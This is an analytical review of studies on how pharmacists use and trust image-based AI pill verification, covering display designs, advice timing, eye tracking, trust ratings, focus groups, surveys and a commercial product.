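Factory inspection closely resembles pill verification. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), Siemens workers compared 200 photographs of electronic products with an image of a faultless one, then approved or rejected each product. All the workers saw a quality score from the AI, and half also saw a heatmap of where it had found a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without a heatmap.

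| Participants | Display | Followed right advice | Overruled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Score | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers | Score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists | Score | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists | Score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |
| Pharmacists | Check plot | 97.2% | 80.7% |
| Pharmacists | Check plot and uncertainty plot | 94.6% | 85.9% |

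Only the factory workers improved on both measures. The heatmap made radiologists more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, while the uncertainty plot made pharmacists less likely to follow it in either case.

A likely reason for the factory result is that a heatmap shows the worker where to look. If it highlights a capacitor, she can inspect the capacitor for faults. A histogram shows a pharmacist that the AI's prediction is uncertain, but not which feature of the pill to recheck. The check plot partly does show this, since a red X next to "imprint" directs her to the imprint. But the radiologists also had a place to look and still followed more wrong advice, perhaps because a lesion is harder to confirm by eye than a missing component.

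### Response times

Pharmacists with the uncertainty plot decided faster than those with only the check plot in all four situations. Lester and colleagues list the averages in the text without saying which situation each pair belongs to. If the pairs follow the order of the paper's accuracy chart, they are:

| Situation | Uncertainty plot | Check plot only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rejection | 5.41 s | 6.33 s |
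| Miss | 5.80 s | 7.72 s |
| Correct approval | 4.82 s | 5.08 s |
| False alarm | 7.61 s | 9.28 s |

This order is plausible because correct approvals would be the quickest decisions and false alarms the slowest. The participant who reported slowing down for red and yellow histograms could still have been faster on average than someone in the other group.

Weighted by the number of bottles in each situation, the average response time was 5.4 seconds with the uncertainty plot and 6.1 seconds without it. The saving would be smaller in a real pharmacy, where nearly all bottles are filled correctly. On correct approvals, the plot saved a quarter of a second per bottle. An average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, so the plot would save it about five minutes a week.

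Pharmacists with the uncertainty plot were also faster than pharmacists without AI, except on false alarms. The check plot alone saved no time in any situation. Part of the difference between the displays may come from differences between the groups, since the group with the uncertainty plot was about seven years younger on average. Each pharmacist also worked without AI, so the researchers could settle this by publishing each group's unaided speed separately.

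### Where the pharmacists looked

Tsai and colleagues used the webcam recordings to analyse fixations, the short pauses when the eyes rest on one spot. Dwell time is the total length of a pharmacist's fixations on one area during one trial.

With AI, 19 to 26% of the pharmacists' fixations went to its displays. The original images received a smaller share of the fixations only because the pharmacists added these extra looks. They averaged 4.4 fixations on the photograph of the bottle without AI, 4.3 with the check plot and 5.1 with the uncertainty plot. Fixations on the reference image stayed at about 2.4 per bottle.

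The AI did change the order in which they looked:

| Area | First look: no AI | First look: check plot | First look: uncertainty plot | Last look: no AI | Last look: check plot | Last look: uncertainty plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference image | 74% | 46% | 34% | 34% | 20% | 10% |
| Bottle image | 26% | 13% | 19% | 66% | 48% | 24% |
| Check plot | – | 42% | 42% | – | 32% | 15% |
| Histogram | – | – | 5% | – | – | 51% |

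Pharmacists with the uncertainty plot looked last at one of the AI's displays for 65% of bottles, about twice as often as the other group. They also agreed with the AI less, so looking there last may not mean they relied on it more. They may have used the histogram as a final check before deciding, or their eyes may have passed over it on the way to the buttons.

Pharmacists looked at the images for longer when the AI's advice was wrong. Their median dwell time on the bottle image was 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. On the reference image, it was 0.54 and 0.41 seconds. Tsai and colleagues interpret the shorter looks after right advice as support for automation bias. The longer looks after wrong advice are more reassuring, because they suggest that pharmacists weren't simply following the AI. If they had been, they would have had no reason to study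 the bottle for longer when the advice was wrong. Harder photographs could also explain part of the difference.

### Longer looks but faster decisions

Pharmacists looked at the bottle image for a median of 0.92 seconds with the uncertainty plot, and 0.80 seconds with either the check plot alone or no AI. Time spent looking at the reference image hardly differed. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the histogram adds to pharmacists' mental work and favour the simpler check plot. Lester and colleagues, who found faster decisions among the same people, favour the uncertainty plot.

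Both results can be true because the measures cover different amounts of time. The median dwell times for all areas add up to about 1.9 seconds with the uncertainty plot and 1.6 with the check plot, but decisions took five seconds or more, so the gaze results leave out most of the response time. The missing time could include reading the prescription text, moving the mouse, moving the eyes between areas and moments when the webcam lost track of the eyes. A pharmacist can look at the bottle for a tenth of a second longer and still finish sooner if she spends less time on everything else.

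A few very slow decisions in the check-plot group would raise its average response time but hardly affect its median dwell time, because extreme values affect averages more than medians.

The rule for removing outliers may matter more. For each dwell time x, the researchers calculated a modified z-score, which usually has the form

0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the observations from their median. They excluded values above 3.5. Judging by the published quartiles, the limit for the bottle image was about three seconds, so the rule would remove some of the slowest and perhaps most careful inspections along with the tracking errors.

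It also seems to have removed a much larger share of the trials without AI. The final data contain 2,449 of the 3,000 trials without AI (82%), 1,365 of the 1,500 with the check plot (91%) and 1,391 of the 1,500 with the uncertainty plot (93%). If all the missing trials had unusually long looks at the bottle, restoring them would raise the median dwell time to roughly 1.05 seconds without AI, 0.89 with the check plot and 1.02 with the uncertainty plot. Pharmacists with the uncertainty plot would then have looked at the bottle about as long as pharmacists without AI, and the conflict with their faster decisions would mostly disappear. Some trials were probably missing for other reasons, so the real correction would be smaller.

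That comparison is even less certain because the no-AI block used different bottles. The two AI display groups saw the same bottles and were missing similar shares of their trials, so neither factor explains the gap between them. But the gap is only 0.12 seconds, and the statistical test treated about 1,400 trials per group as independent although they came from 15 people. Two or three pharmacists who usually look at the bottle for longer could produce much of it.

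The researchers could settle this by analysing gaze and response time on the same trials and reporting how much of each decision's time fell outside the tracked areas.

### Higher trust with less reliance

The mismatch between the trust ratings and the decisions is clearest when the AI was right. The table compares pharmacists who had the uncertainty plot with those who did not.

| AI's advice | Trust afterwards, with the plot | Followed the advice: with the plot | Followed the advice: without it |
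|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | Rose more | 94.1% | 99.2% |
| Correct rejection | Fell, but rose without the plot | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| False alarm | Fell about as much | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| Miss | Fell more | 16.7% | 23.3% |

Pharmacists with the plot gained more trust in the AI after correct approvals, although they had followed that advice less often. They had followed correct rejections more often, yet lost trust after them. Predicting their behaviour from the trust ratings alone would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

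This may be partly because pharmacists rated their trust only after learning whether the AI was right. They also used the slider to rate the AI as a whole, whereas each decision was about one bottle. A pharmacist may think well of an AI that shows its uncertainty and still reject a bottle whenever she has a doubt.

The contrast is between two small groups, and the difference in their trust at the end is uncertain. The contrast doesn't show that the individual pharmacists with the most trust in the AI relied on it least. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not connect trust with accuracy or response time, and the papers on decisions and eye movements don't connect them either.

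Researchers could use existing data to test directly whether trust guides reliance. For each pharmacist, they could compare the trust rating after one bottle with what she did on the next. If trust does guide reliance, she should follow the AI more often after a high rating, including when its advice is wrong.

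## An experiment on when the advice appears

In the first experiment, the AI's advice was on the screen while the pharmacist decided. The advice can also stay hidden until she has decided, and appear only if it differs from her answer. The Michigan group compared the two arrangements in 2024. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports that trust changed by similar amounts under both, but fell slightly further after false alarms when the advice came after the pharmacist's decision.

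### Design of the experiment

The researchers recruited 50 licensed US pharmacists through professional networks in Minnesota, Wisconsin and Michigan and paid each $100. Each pharmacist checked three blocks of 100 bottles. In the advice-first block, the check plot was visible from the start. In the advice-after block, the pharmacist saw only the images and the prescription details, and chose "accept" or "reject". A pop-up appeared only if the AI's advice differed from her choice, alerting her to the disagreement and asking her to confirm or change her answer. The third block had no AI.

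All 50 pharmacists worked under all three conditions, in one of six orders. So differences in age or experience, which complicated the first experiment, can't explain a difference between the conditions. After every bottle in both AI blocks, even if no pop-up had appeared, pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust on the slider.

The advice-after aid appeared later than the advice-first aid, and usually it didn't appear at all. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that each pop-up contradicted the pharmacist and interrupted her work. To test timing alone, researchers would have to show the check plot after every first decision, whether or not the AI agreed with it.

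### How much trust changed

The table gives the statistical model's estimates. The middle column shows the size of the change regardless of direction, so a five-point rise and a five-point fall both count as five.

| Condition | Average size of trust change | Average change after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | 6.1 | −16.0 |
| Advice-after, all bottles | 5.6 | −17.8 |
| Advice-after, pop-up | 15.8 | −18.1 |
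| Advice-after, no pop-up | 2.8 | −10.8 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the experimenters set the order of the blocks. The overall difference in size was not quite significant (P=.06). After false alarms, trust fell 1.9 points further in the advice-after block (95% CI 0.5 to 3.2, P=.008). Kim and colleagues made this comparison for four kinds of outcome and found no significant difference for the other three. Multiplying the P value by four to allow for the four comparisons gives about .03, so the effect may well be real, but it is small compared with the 16-point drop that followed a false alarm anyway.

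Trust fell most, by 18.1 points, after false alarms in which a pharmacist had correctly accepted a bottle and the AI then showed a pop-up questioning her decision. The loss was 7.3 points smaller (95% CI 1.0 to 13.7) after false alarms with no pop-up, in which she had wrongly rejected the bottle herself and the AI agreed. Kim and colleagues suggest that pharmacists treated this as a shared mistake.

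### Why the pop-up comparison is exploratory

Kim and colleagues planned in advance to split the advice-after block into bottles with and without a pop-up, but they call the results exploratory. Whether a pop-up appeared depended on the pharmacist's answer, so the experimenters could not assign pop-ups at random.

Pharmacists were usually right, so when they and the AI disagreed, the AI was usually wrong. Its advice was wrong for 837 of the 1,031 bottles with a pop-up (81%), but for only 51 of the 3,743 without one (1.4%). AI errors reduced trust a lot under any display, so most of the contrast between 15.8 and 2.8 points probably comes from comparing AI errors with AI successes. The interruption itself may have added little.

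Looking only at false alarms removes that problem, but the false alarms without a pop-up involved bottles that the pharmacist had also misjudged. Those pills may have been harder to recognise, or the pharmacists may have been less careful. Researchers could isolate the effect of the pop-up by showing it after a random half of the disagreements.

### Two numbers that appear to be exchanged

For the advice-first block, the paper's table of trust changes lists 76 false alarms and 800 misses. These counts can't be right, because each block was designed to have 16 false alarms and at most five misses. The totals for 50 pharmacists should be about 800 false alarms and no more than 250 misses. The advice-after figures have the same problem.

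The paper's other results indicate that the two counts are swapped but the averages are labeled correctly. The estimated loss after a false alarm has a margin of error of only 1.2 points, whereas 76 ratings would give a margin of more than three.

A second check uses the fact that, for any set of numbers,

average of the squares = mean² + SD²

Squaring a trust change removes its sign, so the average squared change for all bottles with a pop-up can be calculated in two ways. The first uses the overall size of the changes, which had a raw mean of 15.44 and a standard deviation of 26.36, and gives 933. The second combines the four outcomes in proportion to their counts, and gives 370 with the printed counts and 933 with the counts exchanged.

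Even with the counts corrected, the table is a poor basis for deciding which error reduces trust more. In the advice-first block, trust fell by an average of 16.0 points after false alarms and 12.8 after misses. In the first experiment, Kim and colleagues had predicted and found a larger loss after misses. But the new average for misses comes from only 76 ratings and may leave out some of the steepest drops.

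The table includes 1,088 correct rejections, or about 22 per pharmacist, although the network correctly identified only 19 misfills per block. It probably mistook three others for some third drug and so still gave the right advice, as it did in the first experiment. That leaves two misses per block, or 100 in total, of which up to 24 are absent from the table. If 24 drops of 60 points were excluded as extreme trust changes, restoring them would raise the average loss of trust after a miss from about 13 points to 24.

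The corrected counts also strengthen the suspicion that the exclusions removed many rebounds after errors. The remaining changes add up to a fall of 118 points per pharmacist in the advice-first block (previously 71) and 163 in the advice-after block, which is more than the slider allows.

### What pharmacists decided before they saw the advice

A pop-up appeared only when the AI and the pharmacist disagreed, so the corrected counts also show the pharmacists' first decisions in the advice-after block. The counts omit bottles whose trust changes were excluded.

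| Bottle and AI's advice | First decision right | First decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right fill, AI advises accepting | 2,742 | 99, with pop-up |
| Right fill, AI advises rejecting (false alarm) | 769, with pop-up | 29 |
| Misfill, AI advises rejecting | 950 | 95, with pop-up |
| Misfill, AI advises accepting (miss) | 68, with pop-up | 22 |

Pharmacists were right on 94.9% of these first decisions. They accepted 96.4% of the correct fills that the AI would have rejected and 96.5% of the other correct fills. The bottles that the AI misjudged were apparently no harder for pharmacists than the rest.

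In the first experiment, pharmacists accepted only 81 to 86% of correct fills when a false alarm was on the screen, possibly because those photographs were harder. The new figures make it more likely that the red X misled some pharmacists, although the two experiments had different participants and may have used different photographs.

The counts also show how hard it was for the pop-ups to improve accuracy. They gave pharmacists 194 chances to correct a mistake and 837 chances to abandon a right answer. If g is the share of correct pop-ups that pharmacists followed and b the share of wrong ones, then

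change in the number of right decisions = 194g − 837b

This is positive only if g is more than 4.3 times b. A pharmacist who followed 60% of the correct pop-ups would have had to resist at least 86% of the wrong ones to break even.

The pop-ups did better on misfills, where they challenged 95 wrong acceptances and 68 correct rejections. Pharmacists would therefore have caught more misfills overall even if they had followed correct and wrong pop-ups equally often. But for the 68 correct rejections, following the AI would have meant approving the wrong pills.

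At the network's normal accuracy, pop-ups would be right much more often. Suppose pharmacists still made mistakes on 5% of bottles and the AI on 1.5%, independently of each other. Then 1,000 bottles would produce about 49 correct pop-ups and 14 wrong ones. Real pharmacists see far fewer misfills and may reject fewer good bottles, so there would be fewer useful pop-ups. Kim and colleagues add that rare errors may surprise people more, and so affect trust differently.

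### What the trial planned to measure

Kim and colleagues don't report pharmacists' final decisions or response times. The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2024), lists both among its four primary outcomes, along with trust change and the score on Muir and Moray's trust questionnaire. The registry posted results in November 2025, but the 2026 paper covers only the ratings given after each bottle.

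The registered measure of trust change is the average of all the changes in a block. This equals the last rating minus the first, divided by 99, so it can be zero even for a pharmacist whose trust swung wildly. The size of the changes reflects those swings better, but it is a primary outcome only in the paper, not in the registration. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, another copy of the registration, lists 68 participants, while the paper analyses 50.

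### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilization in pharmacists

Kim and colleagues also tested whether pharmacists' trust follows three patterns that Yang and colleagues described in other tasks. They found evidence of all three, though some of it is weaker than it looks.

Each rating was very similar to the one before it, and ratings were less similar when more bottles came between them. This is the evidence for continuity, but almost any lasting attitude would show the same pattern.

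To test for negativity bias, the researchers compared the average size of trust changes after correct advice (2.98 points) and after AI errors, where it was about five times as large (15.80 points, P<.001). But as in the first experiment, the mix of right and wrong advice could by itself produce most of that difference. An experiment in which the AI was right and wrong equally often would be a better test, though few pharmacists would want to use an AI that was wrong half the time.

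The evidence for stabilization is stronger, because the mix of right and wrong advice doesn't produce it automatically. The size of the trust change shrank by 0.402 points with each further error (P=.001) and by 0.037 points with each further correct recommendation (P<.001). If the loss of trust after an error shrank linearly at the first rate, around its average of 15.8 points, a pharmacist would lose about 19 points after the first error and still lose about 12 after the eighteenth.

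The researchers' explanation is that pharmacists reacted less because they had learned what to expect from the AI. Pharmacists may also have grown tired of moving the slider, or already have had it so low that it could not fall much further. Comparing early and late errors that occurred at the same trust rating could help distinguish these explanations.

Trust propensity did not significantly predict changes in trust, and including it in the model did not change the results. It might still predict a pharmacist's overall level of trust. Two pharmacists' trust can change by the same amount after every bottle while one stays near 80 and the other near 50, and propensity might explain that gap.

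### Does either timing lead to better decisions?

Two experiments with other clinicians compared the timing of advice more directly, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues initially selected 24 veterinary radiologists at Mars and divided them into two groups. One group saw each X-ray together with the AI's estimate and its confidence. The other had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. Mars was considering both arrangements for its own use. The researchers balanced the groups by years of experience and by whether the radiologists had labelled images for AI training. According to Kim and colleagues, diagnoses were better when the advice appeared with the X-ray. Radiologists who had already made a provisional diagnosis rarely revised it, and they rated the AI as less useful.

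Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to diagnose clinical cases, with advice appearing either before or after they made their own diagnosis. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the physicians engaged more deeply with the advice and made more accurate final diagnoses when it came after.

These results can both be right. Asking people to decide first makes them less dependent on the AI, which helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right. The better timing may depend on how accurate the AI is compared with its users, and on whether they can recognise a good correction. The cases also differed, and the study at Mars was so small that chance could easily have affected its result.

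Kim and colleagues say that their result agrees with Yin's because trust changes were slightly larger in the advice-first block. This reasoning is hard to follow, because the size of a trust change doesn't show whether the pharmacist made the right decision, and the difference was not quite significant. The final decisions from the advice-after block would be much better evidence.

Advice-after has a likely advantage for pill verification because the pharmacist has to examine the bottle before seeing the AI's recommendation, so she can't approve the bottle just because four boxes are green. The first decisions suggest that she is good at checking bottles without advice. But she would know that a pop-up might catch her mistakes, and over months of work she might check less carefully. A session of 100 bottles with frequent AI errors is unlikely to show that decline.

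### Errors that reassure and errors that prompt a recheck

If the pharmacist accepts a misfill and the AI also misses it, an advice-after aid stays hidden. This happened in 22 of the 90 misses in the table of first decisions. The pharmacist can then infer from the lack of a pop-up that the AI agrees with her, so she has no reason to look again.

In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of false reassurance with 35 students. The task was a puzzle with the same structure as checking a filled bottle. In each of 60 rounds, the student saw a picture of a three-dimensional object and had 15 seconds to find the same object, rotated, among five options. The AI then identified the object in the option the student had chosen. The student could confirm the choice or declare it wrong, and afterwards learned the answer and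 rated the AI.

When a student had chosen the wrong object, the AI could make two errors. It could misidentify the choice as the target object, which falsely reassured the student, or as some third object, which still signaled that something was wrong. In a pharmacy, the AI would approve a misfill if it made the first error and reject it for the wrong reason if it made the second.

| | AI falsely reassured the student | AI's error still flagged a problem |
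|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 24.2% | 62.7% |
| Time for the final answer | 3.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Trust change | −7.0 | −0.8 |

After false reassurance, students usually kept their wrong answer, and they decided faster. They lost little trust after errors that flagged a problem, even though the AI had misidentified the object in both cases. Kim and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. That reaction seems fairly sensible for an aid like this, because a student can still learn from the second kind of error that her choice is wrong.

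The exact size of the difference in trust is uncertain. The paper's text gives it as 8.98 points, but the averages in its table differ by only 6.2. Four students never received false reassurance, and the degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated the two sets of results as coming from different people. The experiment also had no condition without AI, so it can't show how many students would have kept their wrong answer anyway. Students were slightly more confident in their first answers in the cases where they were falsely reassured (52 against 43 out of 100, P=.07), which could account for part of the gap.

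*Beyond Binary Decisions* (Kim, Lester and Yang, 2025) also examined how different types of AI error affect trust and performance. The paper on advice timing cites it among earlier studies that relied mainly on simplified tasks and people without professional expertise. Licensed pharmacists may be harder to reassure than students, since before receiving any advice, they rejected 68 of the 90 misfills that the AI missed.

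Because the two errors differ, a pharmacy choosing between two aids would also learn more from the share of misfills each approves than from the share of pills each identifies correctly.

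## What pharmacists say in focus groups and professional surveys

The check plot and the uncertainty plot came from focus groups that the Michigan team held between September 2021 and July 2022, before it ran its experiments. *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023) describes what eight pharmacists wanted from a pill-checking AI. Professional surveys reach far more pharmacists, but their questions are mostly about AI in general, which many respondents probably take to mean chatbots.

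### Eight pharmacists and a prototype

The researchers recruited through professional email lists. They list the states as Minnesota and Wisconsin in their methods section but as Minnesota and Michigan in their limitations section. Eight pharmacists attended the first two rounds and seven attended the third. The sessions were online, and participants received $100 for each. Only one pharmacist had ever verified prescriptions remotely from images.

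In the first round, participants described how they check bottles and what makes checking harder, such as interruptions, long shifts and pills that look alike. Each then added an AI display to a sample verification screen. In the second round, the researchers showed them an early prototype, which gave a probability for each candidate drug and a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the prediction. In the third, teams of two or three had eight to ten minutes to arrange ready-made elements into the screen they preferred.

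Before showing the prototype, the researchers explained a framework for human-machine teamwork, including concepts such as transparency and calibrated trust, and encouraged participants to keep it in mind. They later used the same framework to analyse the transcripts. These choices may have made transparency look more important to pharmacists than it was. But participants had already asked to see the AI's checking steps in the first round, so their interest in transparency didn't come only from the framework.

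### What the pharmacists asked for

Participants said they work through a mental checklist, and they wanted the AI to check the same items and show the result for each. "I don't want to be guessing," one said about whether the AI had checked a tablet's strength or size. Some proposed a green tick for each match and a red X for each mismatch. Another participant had drawn a percentage match, but said of the ticks, "I liked that better." People in a focus group influence each other, so support for a feature from eight participants is weaker evidence than separate requests for it from eight pharmacists.

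The checklist included the drug code, imprint, colour, shape, size, quantity and bottle label. The check plot leaves out the drug code, size, quantity and label. Leaving out size may matter because size can help distinguish two strengths of a drug, as with the paroxetine tablets. Lester and colleagues report that the group's image data include each pill's size in millimetres, so the plot could probably have included a size box.

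If a bottle held the wrong drug, participants wanted to know which drug it was. They also wanted to see which pills the AI tends to confuse with the prescribed one. They asked to be alerted only when something needed their attention, preferably without a machine voice.

Participants also wanted to handle the pills, enlarge the imprint, and see photographs of the pills from several angles, or on a tray instead of in the bottle. They worried about white pills, which make up 42% of the images in the group's data, and about bottles that contain a mixture of drugs. One suggested also weighing the contents to help verify both the drug and the quantity.

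### Where they disagreed

Some participants wanted to know how likely the AI was to be right, especially if nobody had set a threshold for automatic approval. Others worried that pharmacists would interpret the same probability differently, with one approving a bottle at 85% and another rejecting it. They suggested combining numbers with graphs and explaining both in a tutorial.

They also discussed three ways to divide the work:

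| Arrangement | Hoped-for benefits | Worries |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist checks, and the AI alerts her only if it finds a mismatch | Greater accuracy, less alert fatigue | Over-reliance, more complexity, no time saved |
| The AI checks first, and the pharmacist makes the final check | Faster work, lower costs | Less careful checks once the AI has approved a bottle |
| The AI checks alone, and consults a pharmacist when its confidence is low | More time for other work | Serious errors, especially with high-risk medicines |

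Participants generally preferred a mixture of the second and third arrangements, in which the AI would verify low-risk medicines and pharmacists would review high-risk ones. Some were uncomfortable with leaving any prescription unchecked by a pharmacist. Participants also disagreed about how to measure the risk of a wrong medicine and how confident the AI should be before it could approve a bottle alone.

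The later experiments suggest that a confidence threshold would offer limited protection. In the first one, the AI's confidence was high for both of its misses, so working alone it would probably have released both bottles. Sorting prescriptions by risk can also fail, because the prescribed drug may be low-risk while the one in the bottle is dangerous, and the pharmacy won't know that until someone has identified the pills.

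### Which requests the group later tested

The final prototype had the check plot, the histogram, a picture of the pill that the AI might be confusing with its prediction, and a status of "match", "unmatched" or "unsure". The first experiment used only the check plot and the histogram.

| Request | Test in the two pharmacist experiments |
|---|---|
| A mark for each feature of the pill | Both used the check plot, but neither compared it with plain advice to accept or reject |
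| A display of the AI's confidence | The first compared pharmacists with and without the histogram |
| Alerts only when needed | The second included an aid that appeared only when it disagreed with the pharmacist |
| A picture of the look-alike pill | Not tested |
| An "unsure" option | Not tested; pharmacists had to accept or reject |
| More views of the pills, or their weight | Not tested |

The picture of the look-alike pill might have been the most useful of these against misses. In a miss, all four boxes are green, so the pharmacist has no hint of where to look. The picture showed the AI's second most probable drug. If the AI mistook 40 mg paroxetine for the prescribed 30 mg, its second choice could well be the 40 mg tablet, and the picture would prompt the pharmacist to check whether the imprint was N3 or N4. How much this would help depends on how often the second choice is the pill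 in the bottle. Pharmacists would also have another picture to look at every time.

An "unsure" status looks less promising. It might have changed some of the first experiment's correct rejections from "unmatched" to "unsure", since most of them came with a wide histogram, and it would have left the two confident misses as "match".

The heatmap from the early prototype was also dropped. Zheng and colleagues note that such maps can be unreliable and confusing. But the Siemens factory workers later did better with a heatmap, so it may be worth testing one with pills.

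Pharmacists asked for both a simple screen and more information about the AI's reasoning, which are hard to provide together. Tsai and colleagues concluded that the histogram added to pharmacists' mental work. Focus groups can't show how much information is too much, because participants aren't checking large numbers of bottles while they discuss the design.

### The Royal College of Pharmacy survey

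The UK's Royal College of Pharmacy surveyed pharmacists from 16 to 30 March 2026 and published the results on 1 July. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice* (2026) reports that 104 of 141 respondents (74%) answered yes to "Are there elements of AI tools that give you cause for concern?" But 69 (49%) agreed or strongly agreed that they felt positive about the use of AI tools in pharmacy practice.

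These groups add up to 173, which is 32 more than the number of respondents, so at least 32 people, nearly half of those who felt positive, were also concerned.

The two answers don't contradict each other. The first question is whether anything about AI tools is worrying, so a single worry is enough for a yes, while the second is about the respondent's overall feeling. A pharmacist who likes having AI draft her training materials, but wouldn't let it answer a question about a dose, could honestly answer yes to the first and agree with the second.

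The College asked different groups about their reasons, so the percentages have different bases:

| Respondents | Concern | Another concern |
|---|---|---|
| 104 who had some concern | Errors and false information (92%) | Lack of education or training (72%) |
| 90 who had used AI at work | Accuracy or clinical safety (58%) | Lack of guidance or training (34%) |
| 51 who had not used AI at work | Accuracy or safety (78%) | Unclear governance or accountability (65%) |

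People who hadn't used AI at work mentioned accuracy or safety more often than those who had. Using it may reassure people, or those with the strongest doubts may avoid it. The two groups also answered different questions, with non-users explaining why they didn't use AI.

The College warns that respondents chose to take part and may have been unusually interested in or worried about AI. Hospital pharmacists made up 57% of the sample, and only three respondents worked in community pharmacy, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the views of people who check medicines there.

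### Surveys that ask about dispensing

Two recent surveys included an item on "medication dispensing". In *Navigating the future*, Khaled, Almaghaslah and colleagues (2026) surveyed community pharmacists in the Aseer region of Saudi Arabia. Of the 95 who had already heard of AI, 68 (72%) favoured using it for dispensing. *Attitudes, Willingness, and Barriers Among Hospital Pharmacists Toward Artificial Intelligence Integration* reports that 59 of 93 hospital pharmacists in Qatar (63%) were willing to do so. Both groups were less keen on using AI to counsel patients (65% in Saudi Arabia and 51% in Qatar).

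The Saudi sample is less representative than it first appears. Khaled and colleagues calculated their reported response rate of 49.4% by dividing their 117 participants by the 237 they had aimed to recruit, rather than by the number of pharmacists they invited. Both surveys are also older than their publication dates suggest, since the Saudi researchers had collected their answers by March 2024 and the Qatari researchers by September 2024.

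The larger problem is that "dispensing" can mean counting pills, printing labels or verifying the contents. Drug Topics' *Pharmacists Show Moderate AI Awareness But Need More Training* (2026) links the Saudi preference for AI in dispensing to hospital robots that dispense doses. A pharmacist can welcome a robot that counts tablets and still want to check the result herself.

Some British pharmacists seem to trust automation more for routine dispensing tasks than for final checks. *AI and automation in pharmacy*, an article in the UK trade magazine C+D, describes readers who were broadly happy with the accuracy of automated dispensing. One said it had cut errors "to practically zero". Another found automation useful for menial tasks but "risky to rely on" for final checks. The second comment is about verification, but it is one reader's opinion, and the article gives no sample size or percentages.

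### Chatbots and pill recognition

*Majority of pharmacists expect AI to reduce pharmacy jobs*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a national survey of 1,363 US pharmacists. About 35% expressed some distrust of AI, while 64% thought it could make them more effective and productive. Language models were the most common AI tool, ahead of image generators, so many respondents were probably judging software that writes text.

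The Royal College's respondents mostly used AI for administration, educational material and professional development. The concern they chose most often was a single answer option that covered errors, false information and "hallucinations" (statements that a language model makes up). Pill-recognition software can mistake one tablet for another, but it can't invent a drug interaction or a journal article. A pharmacist can also check the software's answer against the pill in seconds, while a chatbot's claim about a medicine is often harder to check.

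Pharmacists' doubts or enthusiasm about chatbots therefore don't show whether they would trust the check plot. The Qatari researchers defined AI even more broadly, to include any digital tool with automated decision support. Whitaker's survey was instead about pharmacists' trust propensity.

To learn what pharmacists think of pill recognition, researchers would need to show them a specific display and tell them how often it is wrong. Asking "Would you still read the imprint if all four boxes were green?" would be more useful than asking whether they feel positive about AI.

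### Liability, workload and what pharmacists would do

Surveys and focus groups are a good way to learn what pharmacists worry about, including problems that experiments leave out, such as liability. In Qatar, 56% of respondents named concerns about legal action as a barrier to AI. One C+D reader asked who is liable for errors, and another expected responsibility to stay with a named, registered person. According to Pharmacy Magazine (2026), the Pharmacists' Defence Association advises that pharmacists remain accountable for decisions influenced by AI.

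But fear of blame could make a pharmacist rely on the AI either less or more. If she knows she will be held responsible, she might check every imprint and ignore the AI. She might also send back a good bottle because of a red X, since a delay would be easier to defend than overruling a warning that turned out to be right.

Focus-group participants hoped that AI would give them more time for patient care, but feared that they would check less carefully once it had approved a bottle. A heavy workload could make a pharmacist both want the AI and check less carefully when using it.

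Responses to general statements about AI are an even poorer guide to what pharmacists would do. In the Qatari survey, 46% agreed that AI "always makes the best choice" because it never gets tired, while 73% saw its need for human supervision as a barrier, so at least 18 people agreed with both. It would be hard to predict from those answers what any of them would do if the AI approved a tablet with the wrong imprint.

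Pharmacists' predictions in focus groups can also differ from their later behaviour. One participant expected to lose a lot of trust in the AI, and to deactivate it, if the wrong medicine went out. In the timing experiment, trust fell only moderately after a miss, by about 13 points with advice first (which may be an underestimate), but participants had no real patient to worry about. They also couldn't switch the AI off, so the experiment couldn't measure how many would have done so.

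## Evidence from systems in daily use

Pharmacies can already buy software that checks pills by image. Unlike the pharmacists in the Michigan experiments, their staff fill prescriptions for real patients and may never learn whether the software was right. Either difference could change how much they rely on it, but the makers' publicity mostly describes what the products do rather than how pharmacists use them.

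### What Eyecon's pill verification does

Eyecon, a US brand of countertop pill counters, launched a feature called Optical Pill Verification in July 2026. As the machine counts pills under its camera, the software examines each one's size, shape, colour and imprint. It also checks for pills left in the machine's funnel, which could fall into the next patient's bottle. If it finds a discrepancy, it alerts staff immediately.

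Staff can override an alert, and each pharmacy can configure how overrides work and see override activity afterwards. The machine also saves a colour image of every fill in the pharmacy's management system, so someone can look at the pills later. The feature is a paid add-on for one model, the Eyecon 9430, which has the necessary colour camera.

This differs from the Michigan check plot in two ways that matter for trust. First, the Michigan network gives one answer for a whole photograph of overlapping pills, while Eyecon says its software analyses every pill. That could help with bottles containing mixed drugs, which worried the pharmacists in the Michigan focus groups. Second, the alert appears during counting, which is often a technician's job. If the technician deals with it, the pharmacist may see only a tidy image at the final check. Her trust in the software would then depend partly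 on how well the technician handles its alerts.

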